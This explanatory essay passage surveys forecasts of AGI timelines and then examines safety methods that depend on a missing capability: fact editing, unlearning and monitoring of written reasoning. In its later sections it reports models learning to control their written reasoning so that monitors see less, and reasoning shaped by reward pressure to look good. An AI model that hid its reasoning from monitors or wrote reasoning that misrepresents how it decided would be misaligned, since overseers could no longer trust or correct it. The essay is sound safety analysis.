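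The February date deserves the least confidence. Very few simulations survived the filter, and a model that gave the speedup such a low probability may also be wrong about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary. The other methods also rely mostly on what Anthropic and its employees report, so their agreement partly reflects a shared source. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

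### The expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

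The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the experts a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the institute took the median of each answer separately.)

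The panel answered months before METR reported on Anthropic, and its forecast may have been too conservative even at the time. It expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be three to four hours long. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The word "every" in the definition makes the forecast date especially sensitive to missing capabilities. A system could outperform professionals in 95% of occupations and still not count as AGI if the others require months of learning on the job. The forecast date is therefore when the last necessary ability is expected to arrive, as in the illustration with n capabilities.

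A definition can also leave out a missing capability. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, defines a general AI system as one that can pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve interview-style programming problems. None of these tests requires learning that lasts for months, so a system could pass them without continual learning. But assembling the car requires controlling a robot, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes.

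### What the forecasters disagree about

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI that can do all remote work | None stated | Around 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every non-physical job | Sold commercially, at most five times human cost; date assumes arrival before 2100 | Median 2050 |
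| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

The forecasts assume different conditions, which explains some of the gap between them. The expert panel had to allow for regulation, wars and high prices, which the AI Futures Project largely sets aside. But the project's final milestone requires AI to match top experts, while the panel's requires it to match only strong professionals. This stricter definition alone would make the project's date later than the panel's, but it is more than 20 years earlier.

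Forecasters disagree even when they share a definition. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, three of them estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Erdil has since shortened his estimate, partly because AI companies' revenue grew faster than he expected.

Much of Erdil's remaining caution is economic. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average rate. Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so he gives full automation of remote work only a 30% chance within ten years. He also thinks that AI will at first need as much computation as the people it replaces. He calculates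 that, on current trends in chip prices, the world would have more than enough in about 20 years if it spent $10 trillion a year on computation.

A system with every human ability could still be too expensive to replace most people, and economic growth could remain slow even if the system were cheap. Barnett was only 70 to 80% sure that a cheap AI as good as people at everything would make the economy grow by more than 30% a year. People who agree completely about capabilities can therefore forecast rapid economic growth much later than AGI.

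Forecasters who disagree about missing capabilities disagree mostly about research. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research first, after which it could develop whatever else is missing. Erdil thinks a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work, so AI would need most of the same abilities to automate either. He also expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit how much automated researchers could speed up progress. Suppose ten capabilities are missing and research needs only three of them. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the chance of AGI within five years would be about 25% if automated researchers could supply the other seven almost immediately, but 1% if all ten had to arrive separately.

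METR's report on Anthropic supports the view that research can speed up before AI can do everything. It is also a surprise for forecasters other than the AI Futures Project. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026. But a twofold speedup with human researchers still in charge doesn't show that AI could work without them. Naam reports that between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete reliably at OpenAI grew far more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. If benchmark progress stays fast through 2027 and progress on real research still lags behind, research probably requires some ability that the benchmarks don't measure.

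## Safety methods that depend on a capability being absent

Some methods of controlling AI may work only while models lack a particular capability, so the arrival of that capability matters for safety. Leo Gao made this argument in his 2023 comment on the reversal curse. Suppose current models fail at something because they have property X, and people expect later models to succeed because they won't have X. Gao thinks those people should also be suspicious of any alignment proposal (a plan for making AI systems act as people intend) that depends on X.

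The method's success on current models is then weak evidence that it will keep working. Suppose a method works 95% of the time on models with X, and researchers think it's equally likely to depend on X or not. More successes on current models can't change those odds, because the results would be the same either way. If the method would work only 10% of the time without X when it depends on X, and still 95% of the time when it doesn't, its chance of working on a system without X is the average of the two, 52.5%.

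A method that fails today might also work later. Gao gives the example of researchers who believe a model has an internal feature for "truth" and might hope to use it as a lie detector. He thinks it's plausible that the model instead has one feature for text that makes an incorrect claim and a separate one for text in which someone has selected the wrong answer. A detector built on either feature would miss some falsehoods. The same method might work much better on a later model that used one feature for both.

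### One fact stored many times

Gao's main example involves facts that a network stores more than once. He calls them "denormalized", a term from database design. In a normalized database, each row in a table of users might point to a row in a separate table of addresses. If five family members live together, their rows all point to the same address, so correcting a typo there corrects it for all five. Following pointers takes time, so designers sometimes copy the full address into each user's row instead. Correcting one row then leaves the typo in the other four.

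Gao suspects that neural networks often keep such copies of facts that are useful in many situations. If so, he writes, it is probably easy to make a reinforcement-learning policy (a network trained to choose actions) extremely incoherent in a small subset of cases. He expects this to be harder in models that store facts in a more unified way.

A safety method could use this, though he doesn't describe one. Developers might want an agent that is good at ordinary software work but too confused to change its own access rights. If the agent learned about access rights separately for customers' accounts and for its own, training could scramble what it knows about its own account and leave the rest intact. If it stored that knowledge together, the same training would also damage its work for customers.

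The method might still be possible with unified storage, because a network can learn an exception to a general rule. But the agent would still have the knowledge the exception was meant to block, so anything that weakened the exception could restore its competence. Gao offers the example as a guess and reports no experiment on it.

### Edits that change one direction

There is much better evidence about fact editing, which changes a particular fact in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. Developers might use it to correct an error or remove knowledge they consider dangerous.

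*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answer to the reversed question. The researchers inserted false facts, excluding any that a model already treated as true. After one edit, a model generated the claim that Hoagy Carmichael wrote "Tainted Love", but still answered "Ed Cobb" when asked who wrote the song. Xu and colleagues have since added newer models. Across four models, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen 3 8B, no method that directly modified the original weights produced correct answers to more than 4% of the reversed questions.

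Guo and colleagues made one-way edits to LLaDA and Dream, masked diffusion models that can often reverse facts they learned in training. But these edits also left the reversed answers almost unchanged.

| Model | How researchers supplied the new fact | Edited direction | Reverse, before | Reverse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Edited the weights in one direction | 98.5% | 0% | 0.9% |
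| Llama 3 8B | Put it in the prompt with examples | 98.0% | 0% | 51.8% |
| LLaDA 8B | Edited the weights in one direction | 95.5% | 22.4% | 22.5% |
| Dream 7B | Edited the weights in one direction | 94.9% | 20.3% | 20.1% |

The diffusion models start higher because Guo and colleagues didn't exclude facts in the same way, so only the change from before to after is comparable. Guo and colleagues also found that in LLaDA, a reworded version of the original question activated about 61% of the edit, while a reversed question activated 8%. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models can answer in both directions while apparently storing two separate records.

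One-way edits did have some effect on yes-or-no questions. After the edit, Llama 3 correctly accepted about 30% of the reversed statements, and Dream's score on such questions rose from 18% to 32%. As with the multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia facts, the model may be checking the fact in the direction the researchers edited.

Attempts to remove facts from a model can also leave them intact in other languages. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes removing a simple fact from Llama 3.2 1B. About half of the effect carried over to languages with similar words, but much less to Russian and Portuguese. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that unlearning may suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

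Removing a fact could become easier or harder, depending on how models gain two-way inference. If a later model keeps one record of each fact, deleting that record should remove the fact in both directions. But a later model might instead keep separate records and learn to infer one from the other. If a developer deleted only "A is B", that model could still work it out from "B is A". The same deletion would have looked successful on an earlier model that couldn't make the inference.

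### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write before they answer or act. This reasoning is informative partly because models reason less well without writing it. For example, a model that can't silently combine two newly learned facts has to write down the intermediate step, where a monitor can read it. Current models can't do long chains of reasoning internally, and monitoring would reveal less if they could.

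Several OpenAI researchers recognised this early. Gizmodo reports that in 2025 they co-authored a paper describing written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. The evidence in early 2026 was reassuring. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models could not reliably control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when instructed to.

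Six months later the results were worse. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning. According to Forkast, a measure of how far a model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

A new architecture may weaken monitoring further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run their input through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed because they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily alarmed by its effect on Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI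 Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

Training can also make written reasoning less trustworthy without any change to the architecture. If a model's reward depends on how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write reasoning that scores well rather than reflects how it reached its answer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a discussion of Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi says the company exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot".

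OpenAI says its findings about Astra come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It also thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. If so, models still need written reasoning for the hardest tasks, and it still reveals a good deal about them. This could change if models learned to do those tasks without writing out their reasoning, so it should be tested directly and repeatedly.

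### Building the ability into a test model

Gao proposes testing in advance whether a safety method depends on a capability being absent. If researchers expect later systems to have an ability that current ones lack, they can build a test model with that ability and try the method on it. He suggests this partly because researchers have tried and failed to create, for study, models that pursue their own goals. It is reasonable to respond that future models will have something current ones lack, but Gao thinks researchers should then test what that might be.

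Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained 27 small left-to-right transformers on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was. A model could still infer these facts from statements about sons, daughters, husbands and wives. All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could infer the missing ones.

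The successful models appeared to represent each relation as a grid of numbers, M, that connects two people:

score = sum over all i and j of (Alice's number i) × M(i, j) × (Bob's number j)

If M is the grid for "husband", a high score means that Bob is Alice's husband. Swapping the rows and columns of M gives a grid for "wife", which leads from Bob to Alice. In the successful models, when the researchers swapped the rows and columns of a grid they had estimated for one relation, it worked well for the inverse relation. This is much closer to unified storage than anything Coda-Forno and colleagues found.

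Kim and colleagues then made 50 edits to each model, changing a woman's husband each time. Nearly all the edits worked in the direction they had edited. In models that could infer the missing facts, the edits also changed related facts, such as the new husband's wife and the children's father. In the other models, related facts almost never changed. Across the models, the strength of the grid structure explained about 94% of the variation in how well edits spread.

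This supports Gao's expectation that unified storage makes it harder to change a fact for one use only, although Kim and colleagues wanted the edits to spread and didn't try to confine them. The models with two-way inference also preserved unrelated facts better, so it may still be possible to edit a fact and everything that depends on it without damaging the rest of the model.

The test models were small, with about 206 million parameters, and learned only about families. Nobody knows whether large commercial models store facts in a similar way. Researchers also have to guess which ability will arrive and in what form. For example, a test model that used a single record for each fact wouldn't show what happens in one that keeps separate records and infers between them.

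Building the ability early could also help other people build it into more capable systems. A commenter on the original reversal-curse paper asked why the researchers had published work that might advance capabilities more than safety. One author replied that the benefits of understanding the models outweighed the risk, and that he didn't expect the finding to advance capabilities much. That reply is less convincing for research that shows how to supply a missing ability than for research that only demonstrates a failure.

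### Testing again with each new model

One reply to Gao is that developers can retest their safety methods on each new model. This can work well when an ability arrives gradually. Suppose monitoring stays reliable until a model can do more than 40% of hard tasks without writing out its reasoning. If three successive models manage 10%, 18% and 27%, developers can see the limit approaching and start work on a replacement for monitoring.

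If the scores are instead 2%, 2% and 3%, followed by 65%, the first three tests give no warning. Developers who test the fourth model before using it will still discover that monitoring no longer works, but by then they will have a finished model, no replacement for monitoring, and pressure to release the model. The change in Astra illustrates this problem, although two models are too few to establish whether the decline was sudden. OpenAI detected the decline, but the safeguards it announced for Astra included more monitoring of written reasoning.

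Developers who test only finished models can also discover a dangerous ability too late. Induction heads formed during 1 or 2% of a training run, and if a dangerous ability appeared as quickly, a model could have it for most of its training before anyone checked. Frequent tests on snapshots would shorten that period. An algorithmic innovation is easier to prepare for in one respect, because developers know when they are changing the method and can repeat safety tests on small models first. These tests could still miss an ability that appears only at a larger scale.

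Even models trained the same way may need separate tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, two-way inference depended partly on the random seed, so a method could pass on one model and fail on another with the same design. Abilities can also change after testing without a change to the weights, as when GPT-5.6 Sol completed a game after OpenAI changed two settings.

The test has to detect the capability that the safety method assumes is absent. Before Xu and colleagues, researchers tested fact editing only with questions in the edited direction. A developer who repeated such a test on every new model could have recorded success rates near 98% each time without learning whether the edits had begun to spread to the reverse direction.
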